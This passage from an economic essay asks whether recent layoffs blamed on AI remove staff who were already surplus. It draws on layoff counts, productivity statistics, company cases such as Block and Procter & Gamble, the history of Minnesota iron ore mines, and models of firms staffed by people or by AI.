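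Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and AI can do the job for $80,000, so the firm saves $20,000 by replacing the worker. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that made the cut bears $3,500 of this loss, so it gains $16,500 while the ten together lose $15,000. Every firm has the same incentive to cut, and they all end up with lower profits than if none had used AI. A monopolist would bear the whole $35,000, so it would keep the worker. More competition therefore makes the problem worse, contrary to the usual view that competition serves the public.

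If AI costs only $30,000, the saving of $70,000 exceeds the lost sales, and the industry gains from some automation. But each further task is harder to automate than the last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that, with these numbers and very many firms, the firms automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. They recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on other firms.

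The model explains why firms might automate too much, but not why their layoffs would come together. All the firms choose once, at the same time, and each firm's choice does not depend on what the others do, so one firm's layoffs never cause another's. A chain reaction needs something like the example firm's threshold, where lower sales create more surplus staff and make layoffs worthwhile sooner.

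Suppose ten firms like the example firm are in their second year, each with 188 surplus staff, and wages are 70 percent of sales, as in Shleifer and Summers's typical company. If one firm dismisses 228 people and the industry loses $35,000 in sales for each, the ten firms' combined sales fall by about 0.6 percent. Three such cuts would lower sales by 1.7 percent, enough to push the other seven firms over their thresholds.

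This chain reaction depends on workers spending half their pay on what their own industry sells. Insurance workers, for example, do not spend half their pay on insurance. If the share were 5 percent, sales would fall by less than 0.6 percent even if all ten firms made the same cut. Lost spending could set off a spiral only if firms across much of the economy were already cutting jobs, so it might deepen a wave of layoffs but is unlikely to start one.

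Lost wages also turn into profits for the firms' owners or lower prices for their customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume at first that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and show that the problem shrinks when owners do spend. They also accept that in an economy without frictions, interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed and spent whatever the owners saved. They think this adjustment fails when rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through a lasting loss of income. They argue that the firms in their model, which make goods for ordinary households, cannot quickly switch to the luxuries that owners buy.

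They note that business investment overtook consumer spending as the leading contributor to American growth in early 2026, which they consider consistent with strain on demand. It is just as consistent with the objection, since spending on data centers and equipment is also demand. They acknowledge that displacement has not happened on the scale their argument needs. They would look for falling profits together with mass layoffs, and the United States has not had mass layoffs.

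Imitation is a simpler way for cuts to spread. If managers are afraid to go first, as Levanon says, one prominent example makes it easier for the rest. In February 2026, Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. That year ends in February 2027, but layoffs were still rare in October.

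### Layoffs, hiring and the price of AI

A wave of layoffs can only affect people who still have jobs, and by then AI may already have taken many of the openings. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The AI systems do not tire, and each unplaced one applies to five firms per period, while people find openings slowly. A firm dismisses a person when an adequate AI system is available and the wages saved over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing.

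When AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, 12.2 fewer people have jobs at the end of the run than without AI. Layoffs account for 7.2 of these losses and reduced hiring for 5.0. When AI costs as much as a person, firms lay off nobody, but 27.7 fewer people have jobs, entirely because firms fill openings with AI. The loss is smaller when AI is cheaper because firms then expand and hire people as well as AI.

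Near the point where dismissals begin, a small drop in the price of AI sharply increases them. When AI costs 90 percent of the human wage, firms dismiss nobody. At 80 percent, they dismiss 22 people per run, because the saving now covers the cost of firing. This is Levanon's pattern of gradual technological change and sudden layoffs. Yet the number of jobs lost barely changes, from 22.4 to 20.9. If the price of AI falls slowly in the real world, the layoffs could look like the moment the jobs disappeared, although most of the loss had already happened through openings that went to AI.

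In the simulation, unemployment jumps by 8.3 percentage points when AI arrives, and the gap reaches 9.1 points in the next period before narrowing to 2.9 by the middle of the run. About 94 percent of the dismissed workers eventually find another job. But the sudden jump is partly built in, because AI arrives in a single period and every firm follows the same rule for dismissals. The simulation also can't show a backlog building up, because it has no surplus staff and no fixed cost of reorganizing. Wages never change, and Fofanah says that the results show a mechanism and are not estimates for real markets.

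The size of the losses depends mostly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If they buy only a little more, AI raises unemployment by 7.2 points, and if they buy much more, by 0.3 points. Customer demand also affects the backlog, because a firm whose sales grow quickly finds work for its surplus staff and may never reach its threshold.

### How large the backlog could be

The example firm's surplus grows by about 45 people in the first year, but real savings seem to be smaller. In surveys that Meng and Chen (2026) draw on in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, American workers report that generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours. In a firm of 1,000, that is the work of 14 to 22 people in total, less than half of what the example assumes for a single year. Savings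 are probably much larger than average in some work, such as programming. Surveys of workers may also miss AI that runs without a person operating it, which is the kind most likely to replace whole jobs.

It is also unclear whether the saved hours are still inside firms. Most studies find no clear fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, which might suggest that firms are keeping the people whose work AI has reduced. Meng and Chen re-estimated two of these comparisons and found that the data are too imprecise to show this. Even if every saved hour had already turned into lost employment, the fall would be within the margin of error. The backlog of job losses could therefore be anywhere from zero to the equivalent of all the time saved.

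Firms may also hoard labor less than they used to. Galí and van Rens (2019) find that output per hour no longer rises and falls with the economy as it did in Hultgren's records, and that employment now varies more relative to output. They attribute the change to easier hiring, which gives firms less reason to keep people through a slump. If they are right, surplus staff have less time to accumulate. But output per hour would also hold up in recessions if firms had begun to use downturns to cut surplus staff built up in good years, which is what Levanon expects to happen with AI.

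According to the survey figures, AI alone has not brought a typical firm close to a threshold of 200. But it could push a firm to that threshold if 180 of its people already had too little to do. The firm would then dismiss 200 people at once, although AI had taken over the work of only 20.

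## The case that recent "AI layoffs" remove staff who were already surplus

A firm that dismisses 200 people when AI has taken over the work of only 20 will be tempted to blame AI for all the cuts. Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks companies everywhere are blaming AI for too many of their layoffs. In March 2026 he told the podcast 20VC that every large company is overstaffed by at least 25 percent, most by 50 percent and many by 75 percent, and that AI gives them a "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs. Others in the industry, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, call the practice "AI washing" (Angelo 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*).

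### Andreessen's estimate

If "overstaffed by 25 percent" means employing 25 percent more people than the work requires, a company of 1,000 needs 800. At 75 percent, it needs 571. The example firm is overstaffed by 11 percent before it has any AI, which is less than Andreessen estimates for any large company. His lowest figure, 25 percent, corresponds to the average efficiency score of 0.8 that Frantz reports, although such scores cover equipment as well as staff. Andreessen gave no data for his figures.

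In the transcript on Versolexis, he gave two reasons for the layoffs. Interest rates had risen from zero to 5 percent about three years earlier, so companies had to redo their budgets. They had also hired far too many people during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap and remote work had weakened discipline. He argued that AI cannot have been the cause because "until literally December" it was not good enough to do any of the jobs they were cutting.

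Technology companies did hire heavily. Amazon doubled its staff between 2019 and 2021, according to Angelo, and had cut nearly 30,000 jobs in the year before the interview. But a hiring boom in one industry doesn't show that every large company is overstaffed, and this one had ended years earlier. A company that stopped replacing leavers in mid-2022 and lost 8 percent of its staff a year would have been 27 percent smaller by the time Andreessen spoke. Companies that still had surplus pandemic hires in 2026 must have gone on filling vacancies, because they either did not know about the surplus or did not mind it. That seems more like the ordinary slack that Leibenstein and Williamson described than a leftover from the pandemic.

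Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and manages more than $90 billion, according to 20VC's *Marc Andreessen on The Future of Venture Capital* (2026). Fear of job losses feeds demands to regulate AI, so he gains if people stop blaming it. But an investor could profit from the opposite story, because AI companies sell their products by promising to save labor. Andreessen also thinks AI will not displace workers in the future, and points to programmers who use it and work longer hours than before. That is a separate claim, because companies could be badly overstaffed today and AI could still take jobs later.

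If he is right about the size of the surplus, the layoffs so far have removed little of it. American companies with 500 or more workers employ over 60 million people, so a surplus of one in five would be more than 12 million. In the first eleven months of 2026, all US employers, including the government, announced 692,510 job cuts.

### The reasons employers give

That total comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of the job cuts employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 75,321 announced cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October and the most for any November since 2022. The total for the year so far was still 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, which had announced almost 300,000 cuts by November 2025.

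AI's share moved the other way. Employers named it as a reason for 20,992 of November's cuts and for 142,393 in the year to November, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694. But a forecast from the consulting firm Cognizant, which Angelo cites, had suggested that AI-related cuts could pass 500,000 in 2026.

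Employers choose the reason they give for job cuts, and Challenger records it without checking whether it is true. According to CME Group (2026), employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October, although AI did not become less capable over the summer. A few large companies can move the monthly count, and in November one of them was the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G), which plans to shrink its supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent. P&G probably accounts for most of that month's AI total, because consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, and announced cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 a year earlier to 15,790. P&G intends to make its cuts by 2030, and CME Group warns that the count does not separate layoffs due soon from those due much later.

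Some of the growth in "AI layoffs" seems to come from employers changing how they explain cuts. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 cuts between January and October 2026, at least 66,000 more than in the same months of 2025, and most of these employers were technology companies. Yet technology and financial technology companies together announced only about 36,000 more cuts through November than a year before. Employers probably blamed AI in 2026 for tens of thousands of cuts that they would have explained differently in 2025. AI may sometimes be the more accurate explanation, since the technology had improved by 2026.

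Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, recommends reading past the headline. He points out in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that companies often write that they expect AI to cover the work, which means it has not done so yet. "They're just hoping," he says, and they say it because they think investors want to hear it. CFO Brew, a publication for finance executives, reported in November 2026 that a company may also dismiss people in one product area to free money for AI projects in another. AI is then the real reason for the layoffs, even though it does none of the dismissed employees' work.

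### What output per hour can show

Productivity data offer a check that doesn't depend on what companies say. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (January 2026) argues that if AI were replacing workers at scale, productivity would be growing faster, because companies would be producing as much in fewer hours. In general it was not, although the briefing warned that this could change quickly. Oxford Economics suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the true cause was past overhiring.

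The latest American figures are stronger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, shows output per hour in nonfarm business rising at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. A single quarter is unreliable, and the first estimate for this one was 3.6 percent. Over the full year, output per hour grew 2.4 percent, well above the 1.5 percent average of the business cycle that ended in 2019 but barely above the 2.3 percent average since then, a period that began before offices had generative AI.

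Oxford Economics' test still shows little sign that AI is replacing workers at scale across the economy. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also finds little evidence of significant job losses from AI so far. Corporations outside finance may be an exception, since their output per hour rose 5 percent over the year. But they increased their hours slightly in the third quarter, so the gain came from producing more rather than needing fewer people. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) had already reported plenty of evidence in March that AI was raising productivity by helping workers do their jobs better.

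Faster productivity growth would not show whether the dismissed staff had been surplus before AI. If the example firm dismisses its original 100 surplus staff and produces as much as before, output per worker rises by 11 percent without any AI. Slow growth can be evidence against large-scale cuts, whether of surplus staff or of staff replaced by AI. The productivity test also misses any time AI saves at firms that keep their staff, because output per paid hour doesn't change when employees finish early and stay on the payroll.

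The layoffs are also too few for the test to detect. Employers say they are cutting 142,393 jobs because of AI, less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 160 million on American payrolls. If all of those workers had left without any loss of output, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its estimate of output per hour by about 0.3 percent in the December revision alone.

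### Twitter without most of its staff

Twitter's layoffs came too early to be blamed on AI. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff a week later, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many others resigned when he demanded that they commit to long hours. Twitter had grown from about 4,900 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 7,500 two years later. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive for nearly all of that time, apologized after the layoffs for expanding it too quickly. In April 2023 Musk told the BBC that the staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500.

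People could still post, read and buy advertisements, and Twitter continued to release new features, but it became less reliable. In March 2023 a small internal change broke links and images across the site, and Musk called the code "extremely brittle". Two months later the live audio event at which Ron DeSantis announced his run for president kept failing before it could begin. In July, Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Some advertisers had left over looser moderation and Musk's behavior, so the smaller staff explains only part of that loss. Musk admitted to CNBC that the company had probably let go some people it should have kept.

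Twitter kept half its advertising revenue with less than a fifth of its staff, so it earned more than twice as much from advertising per employee as before. That suggests a very large surplus, even by Andreessen's standards. But Twitter's output had shrunk too. Some of the people who left had screened posts or looked after advertisers, work that mattered to the business even though the site ran without it. Twitter is also an extreme case because it was losing money and its buyer had loaded it with debt. Still, it shows that a company can lose thousands of office workers and keep its main product running without AI.

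### Block, before and after its cut

Dorsey also runs Block, the payments company whose February 2026 layoffs he attributed to AI. Block had grown even faster than Twitter, from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023, partly by buying Afterpay, an installment-payment company. Angelo reports that Dorsey conceded overhiring was behind some of the cuts. The layoffs reduced Block's staff from about 10,000 to about 6,000, still over 50 percent more than in 2019.

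The company has done well since. In the third quarter of 2026, Block's gross profit was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, and it raised its forecast for the year, according to *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026). Adjusted operating income, a profit measure that leaves out some unusual costs, rose 92 percent to $923 million. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that rise almost entirely to consumer lending through Cash App. New loans grew 40 percent, and loan losses were also rising.

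*金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, gives figures that help separate the effect of the job cuts on Block's profit from that of its lending. Block spent $636 million on product development in the quarter, 11 percent less than a year earlier. That saved about $79 million, while adjusted operating income rose by about $442 million. Lower development spending accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement, although Block will have saved money in other departments too. The restructuring cost about $495 million, or roughly $124,000 for each of some 4,000 people, more than double the severance assumed for the example firm.

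After eight months, the cut has not visibly damaged Block. That fits both Andreessen's view that the staff were surplus and Dorsey's claim that AI took over their work. In Dorsey's favor, Block has built AI tools for its own staff, and it now sells them to other companies through Builderlab, a product in which people and AI agents work together. The modest drop in development spending is also consistent with Block replacing some salaries with computing costs, but it could equally mean that most of the dismissed people worked outside development.

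### Procter & Gamble's slower path

P&G plans to cut its product supply workforce, which covers manufacturing and logistics, by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, a figure that includes contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). APA's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) puts the staff in the affected areas at 52,000 in 35 countries. Sellers (2026) estimates in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* that the plan would remove 10,000 to 15,000 positions, but notes that P&G has not explained how it will count contractors.

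The plan would shrink the workforce by about 5 to 9 percent a year over four years. If 8 percent of workers left each year and P&G replaced nobody, the workforce would be 28 percent smaller by 2030, close to the top of the range. In practice P&G would have to fill some vacancies, and turnover varies widely among the countries where it operates. Even so, P&G could make much of the reduction through attrition and expiring contracts. Its workers also have time to retrain or look for other jobs, unlike Block's employees.

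P&G's plan is weaker evidence of an existing surplus than the cuts at Twitter and Block. P&G expects to need fewer people once it has installed more automation, and its chief supply officer said that success "heavily depends" on a workforce with the skills to run it. Cost pressure may matter as much as technology. P&G expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax this fiscal year, and Sellers cites a strategist who doubts that all of the planned $10 billion in savings represents new efficiency. P&G may already have had surplus staff in its offices. P&G (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs, about 15 percent of the total, by making teams smaller and roles broader as well as by automating.

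### How an excuse changes the timing

A company that uses AI as an excuse may still dismiss people sooner than it otherwise would have. The example firm keeps its original 100 surplus staff because dismissing them would recover only half the $30 million cost of reorganizing within two years. Suppose blaming AI cuts that cost to $15 million, because employees and customers have heard the same explanation from other companies and accept it more easily. The firm now breaks even within two years and dismisses all 100 at once, although AI has taken over none of their work.

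The table compares this firm with one that waits. Both firms replace everyone who leaves, and AI reduces the staff they need by 5 percent a year. After the first round, any reorganization again costs $30 million.

| Year | Staff needed | Staff at the firm that waits | Staff at the firm that cuts early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1 | 855 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 812 | 1,000 | 900 |
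| 3 | 772 | 772 | 900 |
| 4 | 733 | 772 | 900 |
| 5 | 696 | 772 | 696 |

The firm that waits dismisses 228 people in year three. The firm that cut 100 people at the start has only 128 surplus staff by then, too few to justify another round, so it keeps everyone until year five and then dismisses 204. In the long run both firms need the same number of staff, so the excuse changes when people lose their jobs but not how many do.

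Companies that use AI as an excuse for layoffs today are therefore reducing the backlog of cuts that Levanon expects in the next recession, but only slightly. All the cuts that employers announced in the first eleven months of 2026 come to about 0.4 percent of American jobs, and the total was far higher in 2025, when employers rarely mentioned AI.

The example also shows why arguments about the "real" cause of a layoff can be hard to settle. Of the 228 people whom the waiting firm dismisses in year three, 100 were surplus before AI and 128 became surplus because of it. Neither group alone would have reached the firm's threshold of 200, so the layoffs would not have happened that year without both. An executive who blames AI and a critic who blames overstaffing would each be naming a necessary cause.

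Andreessen's argument that AI cannot be the cause is also weaker for later layoffs. He said that AI was not good enough until December 2025, and Block made its cut two months later. P&G and the insurer Allstate, which also cited AI, announced theirs in November 2026. Companies can now buy systems that do work the models of 2025 could not. Angelo cites a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that AI could already, in theory, perform most tasks in engineering, law, finance and business. If so, a company that dismissed people only in the hope that AI would do their work may find a year later that it can.

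Cappelli doubts that this will happen quickly. He told CFO Brew that language models can replace single tasks but not whole roles, and that companies gain from AI only through a "messy" and often expensive process of redesigning work. Block made its cuts first and is now redesigning its work with 4,000 fewer people.

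## What happens when a cheaper competitor arrives

Block's managers chose when to cut jobs, but a firm losing customers to a cheaper rival has less choice. In Leibenstein's model, firms can stay wasteful as long as their rivals are equally wasteful, so a rival with much lower costs should force them to shed surplus staff quickly. Those cuts may let a firm match the rival's price and survive. But if the rival's cost advantage is larger than the firm's slack, the firm loses its sales anyway, and people who were never surplus lose their jobs too.

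### A century without competition

The iron ore mines around the Great Lakes cut their costs and survived. The first of them opened in Minnesota in the 1880s, and for nearly a century they were the only suppliers to the steelworks along the southern shores of the lakes. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) attributes this lack of competition to transport costs. Iron ore sells for as little as $10 a ton at the mine, and shipping a ton from Brazil to Chicago can cost more than twice that.

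Brazil, the leading exporter in the Atlantic, sold much of its ore to Europe. Its producers would send a ton to Chicago instead only if the Chicago price beat the European price by more than the extra cost of shipping. That put a ceiling on what the local mines could charge:

ceiling price in Chicago = European price + (shipping to Chicago − shipping to Europe)

With 1994 figures, the ceiling is $38.03 + ($24.35 − $6.50) = $55.88. The local mines could therefore charge 47 percent more than the European price before Brazilian ore became a threat. Schmitz compares this protection to a high tariff.

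Mining townships and the United Steelworkers union also took a share of the money. The townships taxed every ton, at about 10 percent of the ore's value. The union negotiated good pay and benefits, along with detailed rules about who could do which job. Competition among the local mines did not change this, because a new mine had to open where the ore was and deal with the same towns and the same union. When Inland Steel opened one in the late 1970s, it worked under essentially the same contract as the others.

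In the early 1980s, steel production around the Atlantic collapsed and European ore prices fell, which lowered the ceiling on ore prices in Chicago. Brazilian ore would have cost over 20 percent more than local ore there in 1978, but over 20 percent less a few years later. By November 1984, importers were offering it to steelmakers in Chicago and Cleveland at $12 to $15 a ton below the price of Minnesota ore.

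### How the mines doubled their output per hour

Output per hour in Minnesota's mines showed little trend in the 1970s, but it was 55 percent above its 1980 level by 1984 and 121 percent above it by 1987. Output per hour also doubled in the American industry as a whole and in Canada, and the mines ended the Brazilian threat in the region.

Schmitz found that none of the usual explanations accounted for much of the gain. Closing the least productive Minnesota mines contributed at most 7 percent of it. There was no major new technology, and investment was at record lows relative to output. American steelmakers, which did adopt much better technology, raised their output per hour by 63 percent between 1980 and 1988, compared with 103 percent at the ore mines. The workforce had not become much more skilled either. Hours worked in Canada fell by 46 percent between 1981 and 1990, or by 43 percent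 after adjusting for workers' age and education.

The mines had changed their work rules. Before the crisis, a machine operator could not replace a fuse, a tire or a light bulb, or even help the repair worker who came to do it. Repair workers belonged to nearly 30 classifications, and each could do only the jobs assigned to his own. A welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could easily have done himself.

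The old rules made the mines hire more people than they needed and also kept machines idle. A truck that needed a small repair stood still until the right person arrived, while the mine's furnaces kept burning fuel. At the end of a shift, a van took each truck driver back to a fixed meeting point and returned with the next one, so the truck could stand idle for half an hour of an eight-hour shift. The new rules therefore raised output and reduced the staff needed.

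Some mines cut the number of repair job classifications from the upper twenties to the low single digits. At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, managers estimated that they needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to maintain and fix their own machines. Repair work fell from 50–55 percent of the mine's hours before the crisis to about 28 percent afterwards. Total employment fell by half, while output returned to its earlier level.

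Suppose the mine had employed 1,000 people, 525 of them in repair. Afterwards it would have had 500, with 140 in repair, so repair workers would have made up 385 of the 500 lost jobs. Even if all 475 other workers had learned to do simple repairs, the two-for-five estimate would account for only 190 of those 385. The merging of the repair trades probably explains much of the rest. Managers also had a reason to make the estimate low, because the union had agreed to a certain number of job cuts and the managers were drafting the rules to make those cuts.

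### When the miners lost their jobs

The mines' surplus staff did not leave in a separate round of cuts. Minnesota's production fell by about half between 1980 and 1982, but output per hour was the same in both years, so hours worked must also have fallen by about half. Output per hour rose only after 1982. The table shows this sequence in round numbers for a mine whose production later recovered fully.

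| | 1980 | 1982 | Late 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Output per hour | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Hours worked | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Miners lost their jobs because steelmakers stopped buying ore. The new work rules then allowed the mines to produce as much as before without hiring them back. Anyone counting job losses would have blamed the slump for every layoff, although half the miners would have returned to work under the old rules.

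The slack also helped the mines survive. Only two of Minnesota's eight mines closed for years at a time, and one of those reopened in 1990. A mine without surplus staff would have found it much harder to cut its costs when the Brazilian offers arrived. Half of the workforce kept their jobs partly because the other half had been surplus. The mines also saved money because the union accepted lower wages and the towns reduced their taxes, so a firm under pressure can cut pay as well as jobs.

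The release of slack was quick for an industry that had changed little in a decade, but output per hour still took about seven years to double. Some slack also remained. In 1993 another Minnesota mine, National, was again close to shutting down. New owners bought it on condition that the work rules change again, and its output per hour surged within a year or so.

### Threat of closure or loss of sales

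The mines faced a collapse in demand as well as a cheaper rival, and either might have made them change. Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez (2002), in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, compared ore producers around the world. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but barely fell around the Pacific. Most Atlantic ore producers doubled their output per worker, while Pacific producers gained little.

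That comparison cannot separate the effect of lost sales from the effect of fear of closure, because the Atlantic producers faced both. Brazil's experience helps to some extent. According to *Mining for Missing Links* (Wirtz 2003), Brazil had also lost sales in Europe, but its ore was so cheap to produce that its mines were in little danger of closing, and its output per worker did not improve. An earlier paper by Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, *Threats to industry survival and labor productivity*, sorted countries by how much danger their mines were in. Productivity typically rose by 50 to 100 percent where many mines might close and hardly at all where none would. Fear of closure seems to have mattered more than lost sales.

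New owners could also remove slack, even without a cheaper competitor. The Robe River mine in Australia was in no danger when new owners replaced its senior managers and abolished its restrictive rules in July 1986. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut for short periods. Within five years, production had risen by about 75 percent and output per hour had tripled. Australia's other mines kept their rules for many more years. Other Pacific producers probably had as much slack as the Atlantic ones, but no rival or new owner made them give it up.

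### Why the rules lasted

If looser rules could double output per hour, the miners and the owners could have adopted them years earlier and shared the gains. One explanation for why they didn't is that miners valued the easier pace, as Alchian and Kessel would predict. Schmitz thinks this is "vastly incomplete", because the rules also idled machines and wasted fuel, which made the work no more pleasant for anyone.

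Schmitz suggests instead that the groups could not agree on how to divide the money or trust each other to keep a bargain. They may also have expected the towns to tax away some of the gain. In Schmitz (2012), *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, he adds that the rules protected workers from one another. If anyone could do any job, managers could play workers off against each other, whereas a group with exclusive rights to certain tasks was sure of its share. Wirtz points out that steel managers had introduced narrow jobs around 1900, on the advice of efficiency experts such as Frederick Taylor. Workers opposed narrow jobs at first, but over the decades they came to defend them and managers came to oppose them.

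The same lack of trust could lead employees to hide the time AI saves them. An employee who expects to lose her job if she reports the savings has a strong reason to keep quiet. That reason weakens when a rival threatens the whole firm, because she may lose her job either way.

### How far the mines generalize

In the 1980s, foreign firms offered cement along the West Coast and the Gulf of Mexico at half the American price. The American industry's union dissolved, work rules loosened, and output per worker doubled in a few years. Schmitz estimates that waste before then had exceeded 20 percent of value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other firms.

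Firms changed less where the danger was milder. The largest US railroads barely loosened their work rules even after the government deregulated trucking and railroads in the 1980s. Carmakers loosened theirs in the parts of the business that imports hit hardest, while plants that built large cars and trucks kept their narrow job classifications for longer.

Competition can also eliminate firms instead of improving them. *Trade as an Engine of Creative Destruction* (Iacovone, Rauch and Winters, 2010) studies Mexican producers during the surge in Chinese exports between 1994 and 2004. The effects were very uneven, and some firms and products survived while others did not.

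The source of the competition may matter too. *What is the Relationship between Competition and Productivity* argues that Schmitz's iron ore mines belong with cases where markets differ in size, and that in those cases more competition goes with higher productivity. Where markets differ in the cost of entry, productivity can rise with competition up to a point and then fall. If AI makes it cheaper to start a company, as seems likely, the iron ore result may be a poor guide.

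Offices should also shed slack more slowly than the mines did. The mines' surplus came from work rules in union contracts, so managers could estimate how many people each rule required. Nobody has such a list of rules for a marketing department. Steelmakers could also compare ore prices by the ton and switch suppliers, while a company that wants to change its insurer or its accounting software has to compare products that differ in many ways.

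### When cutting the surplus is not enough

The mines could match the Brazilian price because their slack was larger than Brazil's advantage. After four years of keeping everyone, the example firm employs 1,000 people and needs 733. Like Shleifer and Summers's typical company, it spends $70 of every $100 of sales on wages and $20 on materials. A rival that needs 733 people for the same output has costs of about $71 and can charge $80. The example firm would lose $10 at that price, but it would make almost $9 if it dismissed its 267 surplus staff.

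Now suppose the rival needs only 400 people, plus AI systems that cost as much as another 100 employees. Its costs are $55, so it can charge $65. The example firm would lose more than $6 at that price even with no surplus staff. Unless it can reorganize as thoroughly as the rival, all 1,000 jobs are at risk, although only 267 were surplus.

Research on industrial robots shows how a competitor's automation affects firms that have not automated. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but these firms were large and employed 20 percent of manufacturing workers. Their total working hours grew about 11 percent more than those of similar firms in the same industry and area.

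Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms shrank when their competitors bought robots. Each additional 10 percentage points of overlap between a firm's sales and those of robot buyers was associated with a 2.5 percent fall in the firm's employment. Across the industry, the robot buyers' expansion raised employment by 0.7 percent and their competitors' decline lowered it by 3.9 percent, for a net loss of 3.2 percent.

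Some of this may not be due to robots, because a strong firm takes customers from its rivals whether or not it automates. On the other hand, the sample includes only firms that stayed in business throughout, so it misses jobs lost at firms that closed. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created in other industries.

Unlike the mines, these competitors seem simply to have become smaller, by a few percent over five years. For each 10 points of overlap, their value added fell by 2.1 percent, almost as much as their employment. If they had been shedding surplus staff, employment should have fallen much more than value added. The estimate for value added is imprecise, but it shows no sign that competition made these firms leaner.

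### A model of human firms and AI firms

The French firms lost ground slowly. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model when AI would instead replace human workers suddenly. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that the model's scenarios are not forecasts.

Firms in the model can employ people, rent copies of an AI system, or both. Each person and AI copy has some skill at particular tasks, which Imas and colleagues call competence, and some ability to work with others, which they call coordination. The supply of people is fixed, but a firm can rent any number of AI copies at a constant price.

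A firm's competence determines how much each member produces at a given firm size. In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which gives more weight to low scores. A coder or a writer alone scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and so scores 5. A human team can therefore outperform an AI that is better than any of its members working alone.

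Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. A bigger firm can divide its work more finely, but each person has to keep up with more colleagues. In the example, output per member is highest when the firm's size is

1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1.

People have a coordination score of 0.75, so output per member is highest in a human firm of six. The best size rises to 34 members at a score of 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because output per member keeps rising as the firm grows. If AI reached that point, a single giant AI firm would supply almost all of a large market.

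Human jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly. In one example, AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators, and a firm employs people and AI side by side. As the AI's skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.3, the firm steadily replaces its coders and writers, whose number falls from 4.58 to zero. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

In the other example, people and AI work in separate firms. The AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. Each person and each AI copy costs 1, so the kind of firm that produces more per member can charge less. The table applies Imas and colleagues' formulas to three stages.

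| AI coordination score | Best size of an AI-only firm | Output per AI copy | Output per person in a human firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| 0.86 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

All 12 coders and writers have jobs when the score is 0.80. Near 0.85, an improvement of one hundredth makes the AI firms cheaper, so every human firm closes and all 12 jobs disappear. The Brazilian offers would have had the same effect on mines with no costs left to cut.

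### What decides between gradual and sudden

The general condition is Proposition 5 of the paper. Suppose all people are of one type and could earn *w* elsewhere, and an AI copy costs *r*. Let *a*(*s*) be the most that a firm can produce per member, at its best size, when a share *s* of its members are people.

If a mixed firm always does better than the weighted average of an all-human firm and an all-AI firm, the curve *a* is concave. Human employment then changes smoothly as AI improves. People disappear from the industry completely only when

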